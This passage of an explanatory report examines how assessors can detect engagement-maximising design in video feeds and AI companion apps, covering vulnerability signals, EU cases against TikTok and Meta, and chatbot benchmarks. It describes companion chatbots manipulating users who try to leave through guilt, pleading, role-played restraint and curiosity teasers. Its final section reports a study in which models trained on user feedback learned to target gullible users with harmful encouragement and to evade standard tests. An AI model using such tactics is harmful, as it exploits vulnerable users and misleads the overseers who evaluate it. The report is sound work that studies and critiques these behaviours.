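| Spending binges, for example on payday | Bursts of spending on gifts to live streamers | Bursts of spending on extra messages or features |

Night use needs careful interpretation. The Commission cites research that the highest-risk gamblers are much more likely than others to play overnight. But a nurse who works nights may be online at three in the morning because she is on her lunch break. A provider would have to compare her use with her usual pattern, and even then a change might only reflect a new shift.

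Failed attempts to stop are stronger evidence because they show what the person wanted. If the nurse sets a 15-minute limit and overrides it on 20 nights out of 22, her behaviour conflicts with the limit she chose. A housebound man who watches for six hours without setting a limit provides no such evidence. Overrides can still mislead, because some people override a limit after changing their minds, and others want to stop but never find the setting.

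Waiting for people to ask for help would miss many of them. In the Commission's 2025 survey, only 47% of people who scored 8 or more on the gambling index had sought support because of their gambling.

The Commission also checks that the share of customers an operator contacts, restricts or otherwise tries to help meets a required minimum, which is the published rate of problem gambling for the products it offers. If that rate were 2%, an operator with 100,000 customers would have to intervene with at least 2,000 of them. Official survey estimates of the rate have differed by a factor of nearly three, so the minimum would depend heavily on which survey was used. No comparable official rate exists for compulsive use of feeds or companions. Even if one did, an operator could meet the minimum by contacting the wrong people, which is one reason the Commission recommends following up a sample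 of customers with a questionnaire.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

Companion providers can also analyse what users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users in a given week showed signs of serious problems:

- 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
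- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Some people belong to more than one of these groups. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The figures date from October 2025 and appear to be OpenAI's latest of this kind, but the company has changed its models since. OpenAI's attachment category is close to emotional reliance because it covers attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

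The share of users who show attachment in a given week is a poor guide to how many have trouble over a year. The annual share would be 0.15% if the same users showed attachment every week, and 7.8% if different users did so each week. The true figure is probably between the two. An assessor would need to know where, because someone who struggles for two weeks after a bereavement needs a different response from someone who is dependent for a year.

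OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure does not measure how reliably anyone can recognise emotional reliance from a transcript.

Anthropic has published more detail about its methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of each problem.

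About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rarer, at about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%). The potential for disempowerment tended to rise with the user's vulnerability, which supports treating vulnerability as a warning sign but doesn't show that vulnerability caused the disempowerment potential.

The widow would probably not be among the 1 in 300. Sharma and colleagues reserve "severe" for people in acute crisis or imminent danger, while "moderate" covers acute distress or a major disruption to someone's life. Their classifier was only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that would include cases where one rating was "moderate" and the other "severe". Confusing those two levels could change the 1 in 300 figure considerably.

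The study counts conversations rather than people, so it cannot show what share of users are vulnerable. A single user in crisis might start twenty conversations in a week. Around 40% of the conversations were about software development, where disempowerment was rare. About 8% of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are more like those on a companion app, had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

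Users also rated conversations with this potential more favorably than the average conversation. A provider therefore cannot use high satisfaction ratings to show that its companion is not exploiting anyone.

These shares are much smaller than the FCA's estimate that 49% of British adults have some characteristic of vulnerability. The FCA measured people's circumstances, while OpenAI and Anthropic looked for visible signs of trouble in a week of conversations. An assessor who switches between these measures without saying so could make the same app seem almost harmless or dangerous to half its users.

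### Why most flags can be wrong

Rare conditions are hard to detect accurately. Suppose an app has 1,000,000 adult users and a detector for emotional reliance with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of reliant users) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of other users unflagged). The share of flagged users who are actually reliant depends heavily on how common emotional reliance is.

| | 0.15% of users reliant | 5% of users reliant |
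|---|---|---|
| Reliant users | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,200 | 40,000 |
| Missed | 300 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 49,925 | 47,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 2% | About 46% |

At the lower rate, so few people have the problem that wrongly flagging 5% of those without it produces over forty times as many false flags as true ones. OpenAI makes the same point about tests for rare diseases. For half the flags to be right at 0.15%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

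A second check would raise the share of flags that are right. Suppose everyone flagged then takes a questionnaire that is as accurate as the first check, with unrelated errors. It would confirm 960 of the reliant users and wrongly confirm about 2,500 others, so 28% of the remaining flags would be right. Together, the two checks would miss 540 of the 1,500 reliant users. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two checks would share some errors. Night-shift workers, for example, might trigger a late-use signal and also report poor sleep on the questionnaire.

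A provider could instead screen only a group in which reliance is more common, such as people who repeatedly override their own limits. If 5% of that group were reliant, nearly half of the people flagged would be reliant, but the provider would miss any reliant people outside the group.

False flags also distort estimates of prevalence. This detector flags 51,125 people, so a provider that simply counted flags would report that 5.1% of users were reliant when the true figure was 0.15%. An assessor who knows the error rates can correct for this:

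prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives a prevalence of (5.1125% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 0.15%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were really 4.9%, the same number of flags would imply a prevalence of 0.28%, almost twice as high. An assessor should therefore ask for a detector's error rates, and how the provider measured them, before relying on any reported share.

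The harm from false flags depends on how the provider responds to them. Locking every flagged account would shut out 49,925 people by mistake, while removing pleas to stay from their conversations would do them almost no harm. British gambling operators must act automatically on strong signs of harm, but must also let customers contest automated decisions that significantly affect them.

### The privacy objection

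CCIA's privacy warning applies to detectors like these, because flagging vulnerable users can mean inferring facts about their health. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership adds that companies might have to do this continually, since vulnerability changes over time. The EU's data protection law prohibits processing health data, with narrow exceptions, and the Court of Justice has extended this protection to information from which sensitive characteristics can be inferred.

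The think tank, like CCIA, has industry backing, but the numbers in the example support its objection. A provider using that detector would create nearly 50,000 false records of emotional reliance and 1,200 true ones. Someone could then leak the records or use them to sell things to the people they describe.

An assessor usually needs to know whether a product exploits vulnerable people, but not who those people are. One way to find out is to recruit a panel of adults who agree to answer questionnaires and share their usage records. The assessor can then check, for instance, whether people who override time limits are more likely to want to stop. The panel would need to be large, because at a prevalence of 0.15%, a panel of 2,000 would include only about three reliant users. Recruiting through bereavement charities or gambling recovery groups would bring in more people at risk, who would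 identify themselves. However, people who hide their late-night use from their families may not volunteer.

Another option is a hold-out test, which removes the companion's pleas for some users and compares total use across groups without labelling anyone as vulnerable. However, an average can hide severe effects on a few people. If the pleas keep 0.15% of users talking for an extra two hours and affect nobody else, average use rises by only about 11 seconds. An assessor should also compare how many people in each group have very long or very late sessions.

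Anthropic's study instead used software to analyze the conversations and produce statistics and summaries of groups, so researchers did not have to read individual users' messages. This greatly reduces exposure, but the software still rated how vulnerable users seemed in individual conversations. Under a strict reading of data protection law, that might count as processing health data even if nobody attaches the ratings to names.

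Suicide risk is the main exception, because a provider must recognize that a person is in crisis before it can offer help. This is difficult because, according to OpenAI, warning signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a provider can accept many false alarms. Contacting a relative, as China's rules can require, reveals something private and would need much stronger evidence.

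## Identifying engagement-maximising tactics in recommender systems

An assessor who has evidence about a feed's users still has to find out what the feed does to hold their attention. A sensible order is to list the feed's features, obtain the ranking objective, read the provider's experiments and internal documents, and then test the feed from outside. An assessor with no power to demand documents may have to go straight from listing features to testing.

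### Listing the features

The first step takes a phone, a new account and a few days. Five features deserve a place on the list:

- **Infinite scroll.** The feed loads more items before the user reaches the end, so there is never an obvious place to stop.
- **Autoplay.** The next video starts without a tap.
- **Notifications.** The assessor should note what triggers each one. A message from a friend is different from an alert that arrives because the user has been away for two days.
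- **Streaks.** A user who misses a day loses the run of rewards.
- **Variable rewards.** Good items turn up at unpredictable intervals, so the next swipe always might be worth it. Deirdre Robertson, an Irish researcher quoted in RTÉ's *European Commission accuses TikTok of creating 'addictive design'*, notes that some people compare this to a slot machine.

For each feature, the assessor should also record the default setting, how many taps it takes to change it, and whether the change remains after an update.

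Variable rewards are the hardest tactic to document. Any feed that predicts people's tastes imperfectly will mix good clips with dull ones, so an uneven feed is not proof that the provider planned the mix. The assessor would need evidence that the provider spaced out the best clips on purpose, or tested different spacings and chose the one that kept people watching longest.

### What the ranking rewards

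Most large feeds rank items by a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + …

The predictions are the software's estimates of what the user will do, and each weight is a number the company sets to reflect how much it values one action. In 2021 The New York Times described an internal TikTok document that contained a simplified formula of this kind. The formula added up the predicted chances that the user would like, comment on or play the video, plus the expected playing time, each multiplied by a weight. The document listed its goals as getting users to come back and increasing the time they spent. TikTok has surely changed its system since, but an assessor should still look for both the formula and the goal it serves.

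Suppose the nurse's video app is choosing between a compilation of kitchen disasters and a short stretching routine for a sore back. It predicts how much of each she will watch, whether she will like it, and whether she would say the next day that it was worth her time. The numbers are invented.

| | Kitchen disasters | Back stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share watched | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.05 | 0.10 |
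| Predicted chance of "worth my time" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Score with weights of 10, 2 and 0 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Score with weights of 8, 2 and 2 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Score with weights of 4, 2 and 6 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

When the rating has no weight, the disaster video ranks well ahead of the stretching video. The order reverses once the company moves about 3.6 points of weight from watch time to the rating. Moving six points therefore puts the stretching video first, even though the nurse and the videos are the same, while moving two leaves the order unchanged. A provider that moved two points could truthfully say that its feed takes account of what users find worthwhile, while showing this nurse exactly what it showed her before.

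The weights can also mislead because they depend on how common each action is. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. If the software puts the chance of a like at 5% and the chance of such a reply at 0.1%, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the reply adds 0.075. The reply then adds only three times as much as the like, although its weight is 150 times as large, so the weights alone would exaggerate any preference for arguments. It is better to ask the provider to rank a sample of real feeds again without the watch-time term, and to report how many of the top twenty items change, than to ask for the weights.

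Even the full ranking formula does not show everything that determines which videos users see. Other software selects the few hundred videos that get a score, and further rules rearrange the results. TikTok, for instance, uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a run of similar videos on themes that are harmless once but may be a problem when repeated. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the company's 2025 risk assessment does not specify how much repetition these models allow. A provider is also maximising engagement, whatever its formula contains, if its managers approve a new notification only when it brings more people back the next day.

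### Experiments and internal documents

Large platforms test most changes on a random share of users before releasing them, so the provider has often already measured the effect of a feature that concerns the assessor. The assessor can ask for the results of any test that changed session length, night use or returns to the app, the measure used to decide whether each change went ahead, and the changes that managers rejected. Rejected changes can be the most revealing. If a test showed that pausing autoplay at midnight helped people stop, and managers dropped the idea because watch time fell, the company knew that autoplay made it harder for people to stop.

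A TikTok experiment became public by accident in October 2024, when NPR, the American public radio network, read badly redacted court papers from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. The papers described a test of a tool that prompted teenagers to stop using the app after a set time. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. The papers also alleged that TikTok had judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. That could be true of the remarks about publicity, but context does little to change the measured drop in use.

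Without such results, a provider can make a safeguard look good by counting how many people use it. Isola finds this weakness in TikTok's risk assessment, which measures user tools by adoption instead of effect. The assessment also rates the risk remaining after safeguards as "Medium", and supports that rating partly with the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the removal figures don't show whether a sad user is still getting a fifth permitted video about sadness.

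Measured results are better evidence than the wording of a company's internal documents. An engineer's excited memo about "hooking" users may describe a project that never launched, and companies that expect lawsuits teach their staff to write less down.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders have three main ways to study a feed. The quickest is to set up scripted test accounts and record what the feed shows them. Amnesty International has used this method on TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty's two major studies of how the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal ones.

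For the more recent study, published in October 2025, Amnesty's researchers registered three accounts in France as 13-year-olds and watched the sad videos that came up. Within 15 to 20 minutes, nearly everything in all three feeds was about mental health, and up to half of it was sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. In a separate test with automated accounts, the share of sad or depressive videos in the feed more than doubled when an account's history included some.

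The study is good evidence of how fast the feed responds, but poor evidence of how many people the feed affects, because it used only three accounts and a researcher who deliberately watches every sad clip is not a typical teenager. It also cannot replace a test of adults, since TikTok applies different settings to younger users, but an assessor could repeat it cheaply with accounts registered as 45-year-olds. To investigate the former gambler's feed, the assessor could use twenty accounts to linger on clips of people winning bets, then press "not interested" on every such clip in ten of them. If those ten still got 11 betting clips in every hundred videos, against 12 for the rest, the button would have almost no effect.

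Compulsive use has to be studied in people, because a script cannot try to stop and fail. EU data protection law lets users obtain a copy of their own data, and some will donate it to researchers. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2024), Savvas Zannettou and colleagues used this method to study 9.2 million recommendations to 347 users. They found that average daily use rose the longer people had been on the app. This could be because the feed gradually got better at keeping people on the app, or because people who disliked it left early, and it is hard to tell which from the donated histories. People willing to donate their viewing history may also differ from other users.

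The third way is to use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives outside researchers access to very large platforms' data. For data that isn't public, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for TikTok and Meta is Ireland. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, publish their results free of charge, and study systemic risks in the EU or how platforms reduce them. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

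The Article 40 route has been fully open only since late October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Under those rules, the data researchers can request includes the results of product tests, so an academic could in principle obtain the kind of experiment that reached NPR by accident. Public data, such as view counts, is supposed to be easier to get, but in October 2025 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had made access to it too burdensome. Regulators have a stronger power under the same article, which lets them order a platform to explain how its recommender works and how it was tested.

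### Feature, objective or effect

An assessor can use this material to support three different claims about a feed: that it contains a suspect feature, that it optimises for engagement, or that it measurably keeps people using it when they would otherwise stop.

| Way to identify a tactic | Evidence needed | What it wrongly catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named feature | Screenshots, settings, a log of notifications | Harmless uses of a listed design | New designs, and ranking that no screenshot shows |
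| Objective | Ranking formula, goals, criteria for approving changes | Feeds where time spent is a fair sign of value | Effects that nobody aimed for |
| Measured effect | A comparison with users who did not get the feature | Improvements that people are glad of | Slow harms, and harms to a few people that an average hides |

Checking for a list of named features is fast and lets companies know in advance what to avoid, but it ignores what each feature is for. TikTok awards badges to people who stay off the app at night, according to RTÉ. A rule against reward badges would cover those as well as badges for watching every day. Companies can also design around the list. An app that replaced infinite scroll with a "next" button but kept the same ranking would pass, even though users would see the same clips in the same order.

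Examining the objective would catch that app. It is also the best way to explain why a feed behaves as it does, because a heavy weight on watch time can lead the software to target the nurse's weakness for one more clip even though nobody programmed it to. But watch time isn't always a bad target. On an app of university lectures, someone who watches for an hour has probably learned more than someone who leaves after a minute. Many tactics also have no objective behind them. For example, a designer may have copied infinite scroll from a competitor because it looked modern.

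Measuring a feature's effect on users comes closest to what matters, but it takes the most resources and usually requires the provider's help. An increase in use also does not show, by itself, whether the feature is an engagement-maximising tactic or an improvement to the product. If a new ranking adds ten minutes a day, the total is the same whether those minutes came from a nurse using the service after midnight or from her neighbour on holiday, who enjoyed them.

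The feature list is therefore best used to decide where to look. Evidence of both objective and effect makes a much stronger case than evidence of either alone, because the objective shows that the provider was aiming for longer use, and the effect shows that the system prolonged use among people who were trying to stop. How much of this evidence the assessor needs depends on the rule.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

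On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that some of these features constantly reward users with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode", and that this may lead to compulsive behaviour.

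Commission officials also told reporters that TikTok had designed its recommender only to increase time spent, according to RTÉ, and linked this to the company's advertising income. "Only" may overstate the case, because the system also has to predict likes and comments, though a company can use those predictions to increase time spent.

The Commission considered that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use. It named only two, the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Frequent opening could indicate compulsive use in adults as much as in children. Both are weaker signs of compulsion than a user overriding a time limit.

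The Commission found that the existing time management tools did not seem to help people control their use, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. It said parental controls may fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. For adults, only the criticism of the time management tools matters. The automatic protections that TikTok described to RTÉ, including a 60-minute limit and an interruption to the feed after 10 p.m., are for teenagers. Adults can choose a daily limit or a sleep reminder, so the nurse has to rely on her willpower, which is in short supply.

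According to the findings, TikTok failed to assess harm to "minors and vulnerable adults", but the press release does not define vulnerable adults or give any evidence specific to them. The studies that officials cited were all about young people. A French parliamentary report found that 8% of 12- to 15-year-olds spent more than five hours on TikTok, a Danish study covered users as young as eight, and a Polish one found that TikTok was the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that most of TikTok's 170 million EU users were children, but the EU has only about 80 million people under 18, so most of those users must be adults.

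The Commission's file, which includes TikTok's internal data, may contain better evidence about adults, but the full findings had not been published by March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The evidence others have offered publicly is thin. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the social media researcher Carolina Are is quoted giving anecdotal evidence about her own need for limits and the changed habits of her parents, who are in their mid-sixties.

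TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. It listed its screen-time tools and argued that scientists disagree about the effects of screen time, citing a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health. This is a fair reply to the statistics about hours, since heavy use is not the same as compulsive use, but it does not address the complaint that TikTok failed to examine signs of compulsion in its own data. The UNICEF study also concerns children, so it does not show that screen time is harmless for adults.

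### What has followed

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced neither a final decision in the addictive design case nor binding commitments from TikTok to change the app. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) sets out parallel preliminary findings against Meta, reached on 10 July. They name the same four features and again mention vulnerable adults, but the example of information that Meta disregarded is once more about minors at night. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default and a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented", but it doesn't specify how much less or how to measure the change.

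On 6 November, the European Commission published a second set of preliminary findings about TikTok's feed, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. They concern "rabbit holes", in which the feed responds to someone's interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image by recommending more and more of them. These findings address the ranking formula much more directly than the first set. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. The Commission also considers the "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often harmful content appears. TikTok said the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted its platform's architecture.

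TikTok accepts in its risk assessment that extended use and repetitive content can harm adults, but it attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform" (quoted in Isola). It also gives one set of ratings to a broad category of risks that covers minors and adults together. An assessor cannot tell from this how likely TikTok thinks its ranking is to harm an adult.

The Commission could still lose in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that TikTok and Meta could not have foreseen the Commission's demands, because the Digital Services Act neither defines addictive design nor mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission's guidelines cover such features, but they interpret a duty to protect minors and only encourage platforms to extend the measures to everyone. The objection is therefore strongest for adults. It is also stronger against an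 order to remove a particular feature than against the finding that TikTok ignored evidence of compulsive use, because a duty to assess risks to wellbeing plainly includes looking at that evidence.

In its earlier case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027 and on Meta's that December, with appeals to follow. Either company could end its case sooner by offering commitments. A settlement might change the feed for adults as well as children, but there would be no ruling on what an assessor has to prove about an adult.

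## Identifying engagement-maximising tactics in companion systems

Autoplay is the same for every user of a video app, so an assessor can quickly find and document it. Companion apps also have features that an assessor can list, such as notifications and paid upgrades. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) annotated by hand the experience of using the five most popular companion apps, looking for anything that encourages one-sided attachment or may manipulate users. But much of what keeps a person talking is text that the model writes for that person and may never write again. A rule against "please don't leave" would be easy to get round, because the model could instead keep a man talking after he says goodnight by asking how his mother's operation went.

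That question could be kind or a tactic to keep the user engaged, and one transcript rarely settles which. Even researchers who plant manipulation on purpose struggle to control it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) scripted manipulative moves for a chatbot to make at set points in live conversations, then had to check that each move had appeared where it should. An assessor therefore needs many conversations, and a moment when the user's wish is clear enough to compare with the system's reply.

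### Manipulative replies to goodbyes

Engagement-maximising tactics can be identified by studying how a companion app responds to a goodbye, because the user has just said they want to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested six companion apps this way. They held a chat of four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply, repeating this 200 times per app for a total of 1,200 replies. Two people then sorted the replies independently, agreed almost every time, and found six manipulative tactics.

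| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint, in words or role-play | Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% |
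| Ignoring the goodbye | Asking about weekend plans as if nobody had said goodbye (invented example) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, used none in 200 replies. So a companion app can work as a product without relying on these tactics, although Flourish's true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

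An early version of this study's paper put the share of manipulative replies to farewells at 43%, while a later version gives 37%, in line with the "more than 37 percent" in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The counts for each app support the lower figure, with 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps that produced any. Including Flourish, which produced none, would lower the share to 31%. The later version's closing discussion still says "nearly half", which looks like a leftover from the higher figure.

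Part of the gap between apps may come from the characters' fictional personalities. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and some people choose a character because it is possessive. An assessor who repeats the audit should save each character's description along with its reply.

Four exchanges are also too few to show how an app treats someone who has used it for months. Interviews suggest that the pressure can take other forms by then. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs of their own, including one that constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also describes users whose chatbots made them feel guilty about leaving. These accounts help identify tactics to look for, but they cannot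 establish how common those tactics are, because people with a story to tell are more likely to come forward.

### What the goodbyes did to users

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In the first of three experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with a plain farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

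| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a plain farewell did. The study's best-known result, an increase of up to 14 times in engagement after goodbye, refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" tactic. That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who got a plain farewell sent almost no messages. The tactic added between three and four messages and lengthened a 15-minute chat by 82 seconds, or about 9%.

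The reasons people stayed matter more to an assessor than how much longer they stayed. Enjoyment, which a provider might cite to explain longer use, did not explain why people stayed in this study. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic. Anger explained some of the extra messages but none of the extra time, which suggests that people sent a quick, angry reply and left. One participant told the pleading companion, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it.

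Guilt did not explain the results either, even for messages designed to cause it, perhaps because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but neither is long enough to form a bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the participants as a general-population sample, so the results may not apply to a widow who has confided in the same companion every night since the funeral.

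The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, though the three final samples add up to 3,458. Only the second and third samples were nationally representative.

Restraint and emotional neglect made people more likely to say they would quit, warn others about the app and hold the company legally liable. The "one more thing" teaser had no significant effect on any of these, even though it kept people longest. A provider that tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore probably drop the sad goodbye and keep the teaser. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intent to manipulate them, which gives providers another reason to prefer tactics that users don't notice. An assessor who looks only for sad goodbyes will miss the tactic that providers are most likely to keep after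 product testing.

### Conversation benchmarks

A benchmark covers situations besides goodbyes. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts, send them to several models, and have graders, usually other AI models, look for particular behaviours in the replies.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. The most relevant here is "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three AI graders assessed each reply. Of the replies to the retention prompts, 77% showed the behaviour, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These models are now several generations old, and because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, ordinary users may see it far less often.

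*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a companionship benchmark from the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, contains 368 prompts based on themes in Reddit posts by people who treated ChatGPT as a companion. The prompts cover topics such as grief, love and preferring the AI to people. A single grader, the model Qwen-3, rated each reply for four behaviours that reinforce companionship, including flattery and prolonging the conversation, and four that maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to other people. All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues warn that boundary-setting declined as users became more vulnerable, but their detailed results vary by model. Claude-4 Sonnet set few boundaries with vulnerable users, while o3-mini set noticeably more.

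The most useful successor so far, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tests recent models in whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, pushing back or revealing something important at planned points. The benchmark tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, against 809 criteria in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good conduct but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. They avoided it in 44.6% of the harm tests on psychological criteria.

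Those totals mix engagement tactics with quite different faults, such as doing a student's work for them. An assessor should check individual criteria, such as whether a model encourages excessive engagement, and read the platform's public transcripts. The assessor should also separate out the results for teenagers, because the models showed more dependence-building behaviour with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults.

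#### What single messages miss

A single-message test cannot detect a companion's repeated pleading. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) deliberately altered models to make them harmful, then tested them on 2,044 single prompts and in 116 conversations of 20 turns. The replies got worse as the conversations went on. Because of the deliberate alteration, this shows that harm can build up, but not that it usually does.

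*CompanionSafe* (2026) measures the effect of conversation length by running 1,300 dialogues afresh at one, three, five and seven turns. The model under test plays a companion character and gets no hint of the test's purpose. This is closer to a real companion app than a bare model answering prompts, because apps add hidden instructions, a character and a memory. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically test the private instructions in commercial products. Still, seven turns is very little compared with talking to the same companion every evening.

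#### How far to trust AI graders

The grader for ImpactBench agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about half expected from guessing. That is good enough to compare models on a common behaviour, but not to establish that an app pleads with 3% of its users, because the grader's mistakes could easily outnumber the real pleas. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it judge the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in only 82.5% of them.

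The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. *CompanionBench* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, since AI graders tend to favour their own model family. Kran and colleagues saw signs of this bias when their Gemini grader judged Gemini models more leniently for promoting their maker's products.

Using several graders should reduce the bias. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) repeated INTIMA's measurements with a panel of three graders, and all three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of judgements. But the scale had just three levels, so two graders could often agree by chance. They could also miss the same things. An assessor should have people read every transcript that a finding depends on.

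### How training can produce manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the apps' goodbyes came from training, developers' instructions, or something else. Training is a plausible source because many developers use feedback from users to adjust their models.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot, a small version of Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training, learned to do so within a few rounds.

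The researchers then made only 2% of the users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment the descriptions included hints that these users were gullible, but the model also targeted them without such hints.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations worked better but sometimes backfired. In a flight-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling.

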